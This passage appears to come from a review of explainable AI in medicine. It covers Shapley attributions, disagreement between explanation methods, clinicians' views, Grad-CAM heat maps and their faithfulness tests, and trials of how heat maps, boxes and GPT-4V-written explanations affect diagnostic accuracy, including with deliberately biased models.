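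Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal shares, an input that never changes the output must get nothing, and when two outputs are added together, each input's share of the sum must equal the sum of its shares. But the rule produces a single answer only after someone has decided how to treat an input as unknown. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one. A developer can, for example, replace the unknown input with a reference patient's value or with values that the known inputs make likely.

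The choice of reference patient can reverse an explanation. Suppose the developer compares our patient with someone who already has high lactate, as many people in intensive care do. The comparison now starts at 20%, low blood pressure gets the remaining 20 points, and lactate gets none. The main reason given for the alert has changed from lactate to blood pressure, although the model, the patient and the prediction are the same.

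Overlapping inputs cause further disagreement. A second hypothetical model starts at a risk of 10%, adds 20 points if either the systolic or the mean blood pressure is low (and no more if both are), and adds 12 points for fast breathing. It gives a patient with all three findings a risk of 42%.

| Method | Low systolic pressure | Low mean pressure | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the finding to a patient with none | 20 | 20 | 12 |
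| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Remove the finding from the full case | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The first method ranks fast breathing last, while the other two rank it first. All three methods also rely on the model's output for a patient with low systolic pressure but normal mean pressure. Such patients are rare, so the model may have learned little about them.

Some disagreements are estimation errors. Calculating the shares exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, which means 1,024 combinations for ten inputs and more than a million for 20. For many models, software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. A clinician who sees two different lists cannot tell whether the methods measure different things or one of them has produced a poor estimate.

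### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this difficulty its name and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. They objected when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave opposite answers on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

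Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions scored. Two methods that scored patches of an image ranked them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is identical), while two that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

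The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Most of them had worked with explanation methods before, so a doctor or nurse would have even less basis for choosing.

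Later researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or trace its causes. The 2023 paper *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, and developers can set how much disagreement to allow. Users then see fewer contradictions, but two explanations that agree can still both be misleading.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to inputs that interact or depend on one another, and splits the data into regions where these effects are small. In the lactate example, one region would contain only patients with low blood pressure. Within it, high lactate always raises the risk from 15% to 40%, so Shapley values and removal both assign high lactate 25 percentage points.

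Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that made equivalent predictions. Models of different types still produced different attributions. A hospital could therefore replace its model with an equally accurate one and get different explanations for its alerts. Both sets of explanations might be faithful, since two models can compute the same prediction in different ways.

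*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly accepts the view that conflicting explanations are useful because each shows a different side of the model, but argues that in a clinic they must still lead to guidance someone can act on. It recommends testing models with several explanation methods before deployment. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The checklist would help a hospital's technical staff compare products, but a nurse responding to an alert would still depend on someone having chosen sensibly beforehand.

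### What clinicians ask for and what developers tell them

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues published an early study of what clinicians want, based on interviews with ten of them. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) summarises the results. The clinicians valued feature attributions for drawing attention to relevant facts about a patient. They found similar cases less useful, because patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. They also wanted to know how certain the model was about each prediction, and did not think accuracy alone was enough.

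Röber and colleagues heard much the same from 11 Dutch clinicians. Most preferred feature attributions to counterfactuals or rules, and about half brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked. Clinicians in more than one study also wanted to see the model's uncertainty. Six of the Australian intensive care staff mentioned certainty or possible bias. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Danish psychologists interviewed valued plots of how confident a screening model was. Feature attributions do not supply this information, since lactate can get 17.5 points whether the model was trained on ten patients like this one or ten thousand.

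For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts who built or introduced models in health care. The interviews took place in late 2024. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it excluded, so that they could judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them. In one example from the paper, a tool called INFLUENCE was applied to decisions about initial breast cancer treatment, although it estimates the risk that the cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. A feature attribution would not expose this mistake, because it divides whatever estimate the model produces among the input features.

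Clinicians also had trouble with standard performance measures. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 was still not good if its balance between missed cases and false alarms was wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what such figures meant but not whether they were good. They wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment decision on.

In a later paper, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, the group (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same interviews and reported that clinicians emphasised how to interpret an output and act on it, whereas AI experts emphasised performance figures and technical settings. One AI expert remarked that doctors know a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 is random, but that their understanding stops there.

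The AI experts also wanted clinicians to know about a model's training population, uncertainty and limits, so the gap is not simply a result of developers failing to listen. Several said they could not write useful warnings alone because they lacked the clinical background to recognise which limitations were dangerous. Clinicians could not assess the model. Guidance on when to act on an output therefore needs both clinical and technical knowledge, whereas developers can publish an AUC on their own.

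The second paper also questions the first one's assumption that more and better information would make clinicians use AI safely. Some clinicians preferred to learn by trying things out. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This improvised counterfactual shows how the model treats age, but the doctor still has to guess whether the patient will respond to treatment like an average 70-year-old.

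These two papers use the same 16 interviews, so they are not independent evidence. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in AI. Mingels and colleagues also suspected that some participants did not know enough about AI to fully describe what they needed.

### How clinicians read the explanations they prefer

Staff at an American HIV clinic wanted help with the next step more than they wanted a risk score. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports how 16 of them, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, responded to a mock-up that showed a patient's risk of treatment failure. One said that they could already see the risk from the patient's viral load, and that the important thing was "something to intervene on".

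Some therefore read the attributions as a list of problems to fix. The same clinician said that if homelessness accounted for part of a patient's 67% risk, social workers might find the patient housing. Another would concentrate on transport if it made up half of the risk. Housing and transport may well help these patients, but the attributions do not show by how much, because they describe the model, not the causes of treatment failure. If two methods ranked homelessness and transport differently, a team working down the list would spend its time on different problems depending on the method.

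*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) compared three explanation formats with 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists. Each participant saw the same prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen, with three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule giving two conditions that were enough for the model to predict a high risk. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. They liked that it was quick to read, and many said it agreed with their clinical experience. Most found the rule too simple, and one complained that they already knew the information in it.

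Clinicians did not always understand the format they preferred. Seven participants were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value was. Six misread the counterfactual table. Its rows showed alternative sets of blood results that would have lowered the risk, but these participants thought the rows showed one patient's results over time. A cardiologist also worried that a row with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The researchers had briefly introduced each format before asking about it, so clinicians who saw these displays without an introduction might misread them more often.

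### Whether stated wishes predict better decisions

None of these interviews measured whether explanations improved a decision. Haas and colleagues asked about satisfaction with one case, and the HIV mock-up showed illustrative risk levels instead of live predictions. The intensive care staff saw only correct alerts, so their tolerance of conflicting explanations is little evidence of what would happen if an alert were wrong and one of its two explanations made it look convincing.

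Clinicians' preferences may not lead to better decisions, because clinicians tend to trust explanations that fit what they already think. An explanation can be most useful when it looks odd, because the oddness may reveal an error in the model, like the asthma rule. A hospital that chose the attribution method whose reasons seemed most sensible might discard the one that exposed such an error.

The clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed preferred feature attributions because anyone could understand them at a glance, but some had doubts about that simplicity. One asked whether it was really that simple, and another found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". Röber and colleagues warn that these charts can give a false sense of understanding and strengthen confirmation bias, especially when they show what the doctor expected.

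The way clinicians use explanations also gives the choice of method more influence than it may seem to have. In the HIV clinic, they were most interested in an explanation when the prediction clashed with their own view, and one of the intensive care doctors said that a plausible explanation would then make them rethink. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the 40% alert in the lactate example and knows that her patient has just had a seizure, which can briefly raise lactate. If the explanation compares the patient with someone who has neither finding, lactate appears as the main reason and she dismisses the alert. If it compares the patient with someone who already has high lactate, blood pressure appears as the only reason and she acts on the alert. Her decision therefore depends on the developer's choice of reference patient, which she probably never sees.

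Experiments that measure decisions are a better guide than interviews to whether explanations help, and researchers have run them with chest X-rays and with written explanations. Interviews are more dependable for finding out what clinicians will ignore or misunderstand. For example, the HIV mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and staff could not tell when the results came from, which is reason enough to add dates without running a trial.

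To test whether contradictory explanations matter in intensive care, researchers would have to show clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect alerts and randomly assign each clinician to one of the two explanation methods. They could then count how many correct alerts each group acted on and how many incorrect ones it dismissed. Rahman and colleagues suggest a step toward this, a study of plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

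## Heat maps and biased advice on chest X-rays

Several of the largest experiments on explanations and clinical decisions have used chest X-rays. Doctors in many specialties read these images, and the usual explanation is a heat map, which takes seconds to look at. A doctor who sees colour over the patient's lung may feel reassured that the model based its answer on the lung. That is justified only if the heat map is faithful to what the model used, which depends on how the software produces it.

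### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what has become the most common heat-map method in medical imaging. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the detector responded in each part of the image. One detector might respond to hazy patches and another to the edges of bones. These roles emerge during training without anyone assigning them.

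Suppose the model gives an X-ray a score *y<sup>c</sup>* for class *c*, such as pneumonia. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient. The average gradient over all *Z* cells of feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* is the weight of that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

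The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, it stretches this grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Here is an invented example with two detectors and a grid of four cells. The haze detector has a weight of 0.5, so haze raises the pneumonia score. The edge detector has a weight of −0.25.

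| Part of the image | Haze detector | Edge detector | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Lower right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor would see colour only in the lower left. She could not tell that haze was responsible, because the same numbers would have produced the same picture if the first detector had responded to a heart monitor wire instead. ReLU also removes the evidence against pneumonia in the upper half of the image, so the heat map doesn't show it.

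The heat map is also coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had final grids of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres across, so colour meant for a small spot on the lung could easily spread onto a rib.

### Tests of whether heat maps describe the model

Nobody knows what the correct heat map for a prediction looks like, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Adebayo and colleagues proposed an influential test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heat map that describes the network should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. For example, a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has input gradients *w*₁ and *w*₂, so an explanation made of these gradients must change when the weights do.

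Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights layer by layer until none of the training was left, and also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others. A related test compares the original network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which leave it nothing real to learn. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose heat maps depended too little on the model or its training data. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a more detailed one. Plain Grad-CAM passed the tests.

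The failures were worrying because the sharp pictures looked convincing. If a method outlines the lungs and heart equally well for a trained and an untrained network, its pictures show the structure of the X-ray rather than what the network learned.

However, the test has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task. The researchers built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained different networks to attend to different objects. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. Its heat maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network. Passing also does not prove that a heat map is faithful, since the map can change with the weights and still describe them badly.

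More recent tests check whether the coloured regions are enough for the model to reach its answer. The software starts with little of the image, restores the regions that the heat map ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's original prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, published in 2024, applied this test to chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than restoring regions at random (0.683), while the best method scored 0.735. Yet Grad-CAM's heat maps looked more focused to the researchers, and a second measure supported their impression, so they advised caution about the restoration measure. That is reasonable, because a network may respond oddly to fragments of an X-ray, but a heat map's tidy appearance is not evidence that it is faithful to the model.

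### Whether the colour falls on the disease

A doctor might also use a heat map to find a lesion. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located disease best of the seven, but all of them did worse than the radiologists, especially on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

Grad-CAM's accuracy in locating objects was limited from the start. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area. In a standard test that requires both naming and locating the object, this method failed on 56.5% of photographs, including the 30.4% in which the network misnamed the object.

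Heat maps still have trouble locating targets on breast X-rays. In the main benchmark covered by *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review of 14 studies, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the "pointing game", which measures how often the hottest point of a heat map falls on the target. None of the 14 studies measured how the explanations affected radiologists' readings.

These results matter to a doctor who wants help finding a lesion, but they do not measure faithfulness, which is whether a heat map shows the evidence the model used. If a model predicts pneumonia from the bones, a faithful heat map will highlight the bones and miss the lungs. A heat map that always coloured the diseased area would hide the model's error. When a heat map misses the diseased area, a doctor cannot tell from the map alone whether the model used the wrong evidence or the heat map method marked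 the wrong place.

### COVID-19 detectors and the case for validation

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers reported many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such models, which failed in new hospitals, relied on features unrelated to the disease.

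DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had collected the training images. If most X-rays of patients with COVID-19 come from one group of hospitals and most X-rays of other patients come from another, a model can do well by recognising the lettering each hospital prints in the corner, without learning anything about lungs.

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a well-known argument against relying on such explanations at the bedside. A heat map shows which region affected the output, but the viewer has to guess which feature there the model used. A doctor who sees colour over a hazy patch of lung will probably assume that the model used the haze, because she would have. In the four-cell example, she could not tell whether it had used the haze or a wire. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that explanations of single outputs cannot replace thorough validation.

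*To explain or not to explain?* describes the related position that health professionals care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it. On this view, a system that has proved accurate enough does not also need to provide explanations.

The COVID-19 models show why validation may not be enough on its own. DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing a model on images from elsewhere does not guarantee that it relies on signs of disease. If a second hospital also X-rays its sickest patients lying down, a model that has learned to recognise the position will pass there too. The pneumonia model had the same problem, because the patients with asthma in its test data had also received intensive care. In both cases, someone had to examine the model, or an account of it, to find a problem that the accuracy figures did not reveal.

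This is a strong argument for using explanations to audit models, and it is compatible with the objection to using them for single patients. An auditor can look at hundreds of heat maps and notice that the colour keeps falling on a corner label. She can then test whether the model relies on the label by covering it, running the model again and seeing whether its predictions change. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, from 2025, recommends a similar comparison between the inputs that contributed most to a model's correct predictions and those that contributed most to its errors. A doctor with one heat map for one patient can't make either comparison.

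Auditors who rely on heat maps will also miss some shortcuts. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the experiment described below, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. If it recognised women from tissue that overlaps the heart and lungs on an X-ray, the heat map would highlight the area a cardiologist expects it to.

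Even radiologists who can question an explanation find only the errors it exposes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that grades how far a cancer has spread, compared several types of explanation. One type let radiologists check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not assess how the software reached the overall stage. Radiologists most trusted the type that followed clinical reasoning, though it required more mental effort.

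### Deliberately biased advice on respiratory failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is using the wrong evidence. Regulatory guidance had called for AI models to come with explanations, partly so that clinicians could catch the models' errors.

In an online experiment between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each description included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing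 of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

Each clinician saw nine patients. The first two came without AI advice, to measure the clinician's unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's estimates for the three diseases, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the model's estimates and 231 to see only the estimates.

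For three of the six patients, the estimates came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that model's heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the bones, where the model had found signs of age such as low bone density, and not the lungs.

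| Advice | Heat map | Accuracy | Change from accuracy alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | No | 75.9% | +2.9 points (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 points (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | No | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A clinician who recognised the bias and ignored the advice would have stayed at about 73% accuracy. Clinicians with heat maps instead lost 9.1 points. The maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect may be nothing, a slight worsening, or the recovery of more than half of the lost accuracy. Clinicians with heat maps still made many more mistakes with biased advice than with no advice, although the experiment does not prove that the maps are useless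 against bias.

Combining these estimates gives a rough limit on how often a model's advice could be biased before clinicians would do better without it. Without heat maps, the 2.9-point gain from standard advice and the 11.3-point loss from biased advice cancel out when about 20% of the advice is biased. With heat maps, the gain is 4.4 points and the loss is 9.1, which raises the limit to about 33%. These limits are rough because chance could explain the difference between the two groups. They suggest that a small benefit from heat maps might be worth having, but that hospitals cannot treat them as a safeguard.

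Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had intended the biased heat maps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that they highlighted only areas unrelated to the patient's condition. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

There are several possible reasons why the obvious maps did so little. Clinicians may not have looked at them carefully. They may have thought the colour over the ribs was just imprecise, a sensible guess about a coarse method. Or they may have thought the model had detected something in the bones that they could not see. Jabbour's own account was that clinicians have to understand both what this kind of explanation communicates and the particular one in front of them.

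The participants were hospital clinicians who make treatment decisions, not radiologists, and they were younger than average for their profession. Clinicians with more training in reading images might have interpreted the heat maps better. The participants also answered a web survey, where mistakes could not harm patients, so they may have taken less care than they would on a ward.

### Radiologists with and without heat maps

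In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Every radiologist saw the same model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the heat map.

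The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of lesions found and the percentage of lesion-free images correctly cleared. On this measure, someone can't score well on a set of mostly normal images by calling them all normal. The clearance rates in the table are derived from the other figures.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
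| Images with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Images without lesions cleared | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gain of 4.7 points in balanced accuracy (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) came entirely from fewer false alarms, about 10 per radiologist instead of 14. This is a useful improvement because a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan, but the heat maps did not help anyone find more lesions.

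The heat maps also did not help radiologists catch the model's errors. The model was right on 45 of the 50 images. Radiologists with heat maps followed about 37 of the 45 correct predictions, compared with 33 in the other group. They overruled an average of 2.5 of the five wrong predictions, compared with 2.9 in the other group. Heat maps thus made radiologists follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, though with only five errors per person, the drop in overruling may be due to chance.

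This persuasion helped because the radiologists had been rejecting more than a quarter of the model's correct predictions. The same heat maps might have harmed a group that already followed nearly all of the model's advice.

Senoner and colleagues suggested that Jabbour's participants may have benefited less because they had also seen biased explanations, which could have lowered their trust in the good ones. If so, an experiment that shows participants only a sound model will overstate how much heat maps help when a model sometimes makes serious errors.

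The same team ran a version of the experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who inspected pictures of circuit boards. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Unlike the radiologists, the workers also became better at overruling wrong predictions, catching 96.9% of them instead of 86.4%. The groups may have differed because the workers could check a highlighted spot more easily. A worker can see whether a component is missing from a board, but a radiologist still has to decide what a highlighted shadow is.

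### Arrows and boxes drawn by radiologists

Some experiments have replaced heat maps with marks made by people. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays and suggested diagnoses to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. For half the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The participants believed the advice came from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, but a radiologist on the research team had written all of it and placed the arrows.

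The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency medicine doctors and by 3.4 points among the radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues concluded that doctors without specialist training in reading images benefit most, which would be valuable in hospitals that have no radiologist at night. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, the non-specialists were right 86.8% of the time, almost as often as radiologists given no arrows and advice labelled as human (88.0%).

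The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. The estimates of 5.7 and 3.4 points are close, and the statistical model included no test of whether the effect of arrows depended on specialty. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help them considerably.

A more serious problem is that all the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. The experiment could therefore measure only whether arrows made doctors agree more, not whether arrows would also make them accept wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that doctors in their earlier experiment often failed to reject wrong advice, and expect that these participants would have failed too.

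Another experiment did include wrong advice. In 2022, 132 US radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Six suggestions were correct and two were incorrect. Each suggestion came with either a *local explanation*, which accounts for a single output, or a *global explanation*, which describes how a system works in general. The local explanations were boxes around the relevant part of the X-ray. The global explanations showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a statement that the system had found the patient's image similar to it. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds of explanation.

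| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Physicians with boxes did better when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the small difference between them was not significant. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, treating speed as a sign of reliance without checking. Boxes made physicians agree faster with both correct and incorrect advice. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so their ratings would not have revealed this effect.

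When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes also depended on the system's stated confidence. Internal and emergency physicians gained from boxes only when that confidence was high, while radiologists gained only when it was low. Perhaps high-confidence advice with a precise box persuaded the non-radiologists, while radiologists readily dismissed low-confidence advice unless a box marked an area for them to check.

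No group in this experiment received advice without an explanation, so the results show that boxes worked better than comparison images when the advice was correct, but not whether either worked better than advice alone. Both experiments also tested ideal explanations. A radiologist's arrow points at the disease, whereas a Grad-CAM map shows what affected a network's score. Doctors may benefit from being shown the right place to look without learning anything about the model.

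Physicians seem to prefer this kind of help too. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people to rate explanations of X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. They describe all 33 as physicians, although 15% were medical students. 88% of participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but the group rated heat maps below no explanation on three of four questions.

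| Average rating | No explanation | Heat map | Box | Box and written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

The participants also saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each format. Across the formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. They made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but even with the favourite format, a box with a report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. Each format was tested with only two diagnoses, so the ranking may reflect which X-rays were harder. The survey is better evidence that people can like an explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

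### What the positive studies compared

Explanations appear to have a much better record in a large review. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured diagnostic performance or decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

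Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies with either of two baselines, clinicians using AI without explanations or clinicians using no AI. A study that used the second baseline will come out positive if the model's predictions help, even when the explanations add nothing. The review's tally combines the two, so it cannot show how many of the 23 positive results reflect a benefit from the explanations themselves.

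In one study cited in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The review cites the full six-point rise as a positive effect, although 5.2 points came from the prediction and the 0.8 points added with the heat map were not statistically significant. When the heat map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

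Other studies in the review that compared explanations with the prediction alone were also discouraging. Adding heat maps to predictions did not make sixteen orthopaedic doctors more accurate. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI advice. Senoner's experiment is an important and fairly large exception.

Most of the evidence in the review is weak. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. The largest study had 118 participants, so the review cannot include Jabbour's experiment with 457 clinicians. The review also left out studies of hand-drawn explanations. One of these, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, found that heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

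Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting errors, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, even on deliberately misclassified cases.

Of the two studies that found an improvement, one presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such formats make clinicians actively compare possibilities, and they consider example-based explanations more promising than heat maps.

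That hypothesis is reasonable but has little support. The two studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The strongest evidence that Ud Din and colleagues cite in favor of examples is the study in which 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to heat maps, but those participants were not experts. Physicians reading chest X-rays did worse with comparison images than with boxes when the advice was correct, and no better when it was wrong. The sonographers in the Oxford experiment also gained little from matching images.

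Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical care, and their results conflict. One reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres. In another, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

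## Written explanations from language models in dermatology and radiology

Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can describe the evidence for a diagnosis, such as a mole's irregular border, or masses in the eye and the liver that suggest a cancer that has spread. A doctor can then compare the description with the image. Language models can easily produce such explanations for almost any diagnosis, including an incorrect one.

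Two large trials of written explanations, both published in 2026, conflict less than they seem to because they made different comparisons. In one, primary care physicians gained less from written explanations than from a prediction alone. In the other, radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who read a short answer.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two online experiments. Nature Medicine published the paper in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image model made a prediction for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that each person received ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

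One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other groups also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the written explanations. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy from their accuracy without AI, in percentage points.

| Shown to participants | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
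|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation formats that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Explanations would produce this pattern if they only persuaded readers to accept the model's output. Explanations that helped readers spot errors would have reduced the harm.

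The differences between formats are less certain than they appear in the table. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations did not significantly change accuracy either when the prediction was right or when it was wrong. But they significantly widened the gap in accuracy between the two cases, by 11.3 points.

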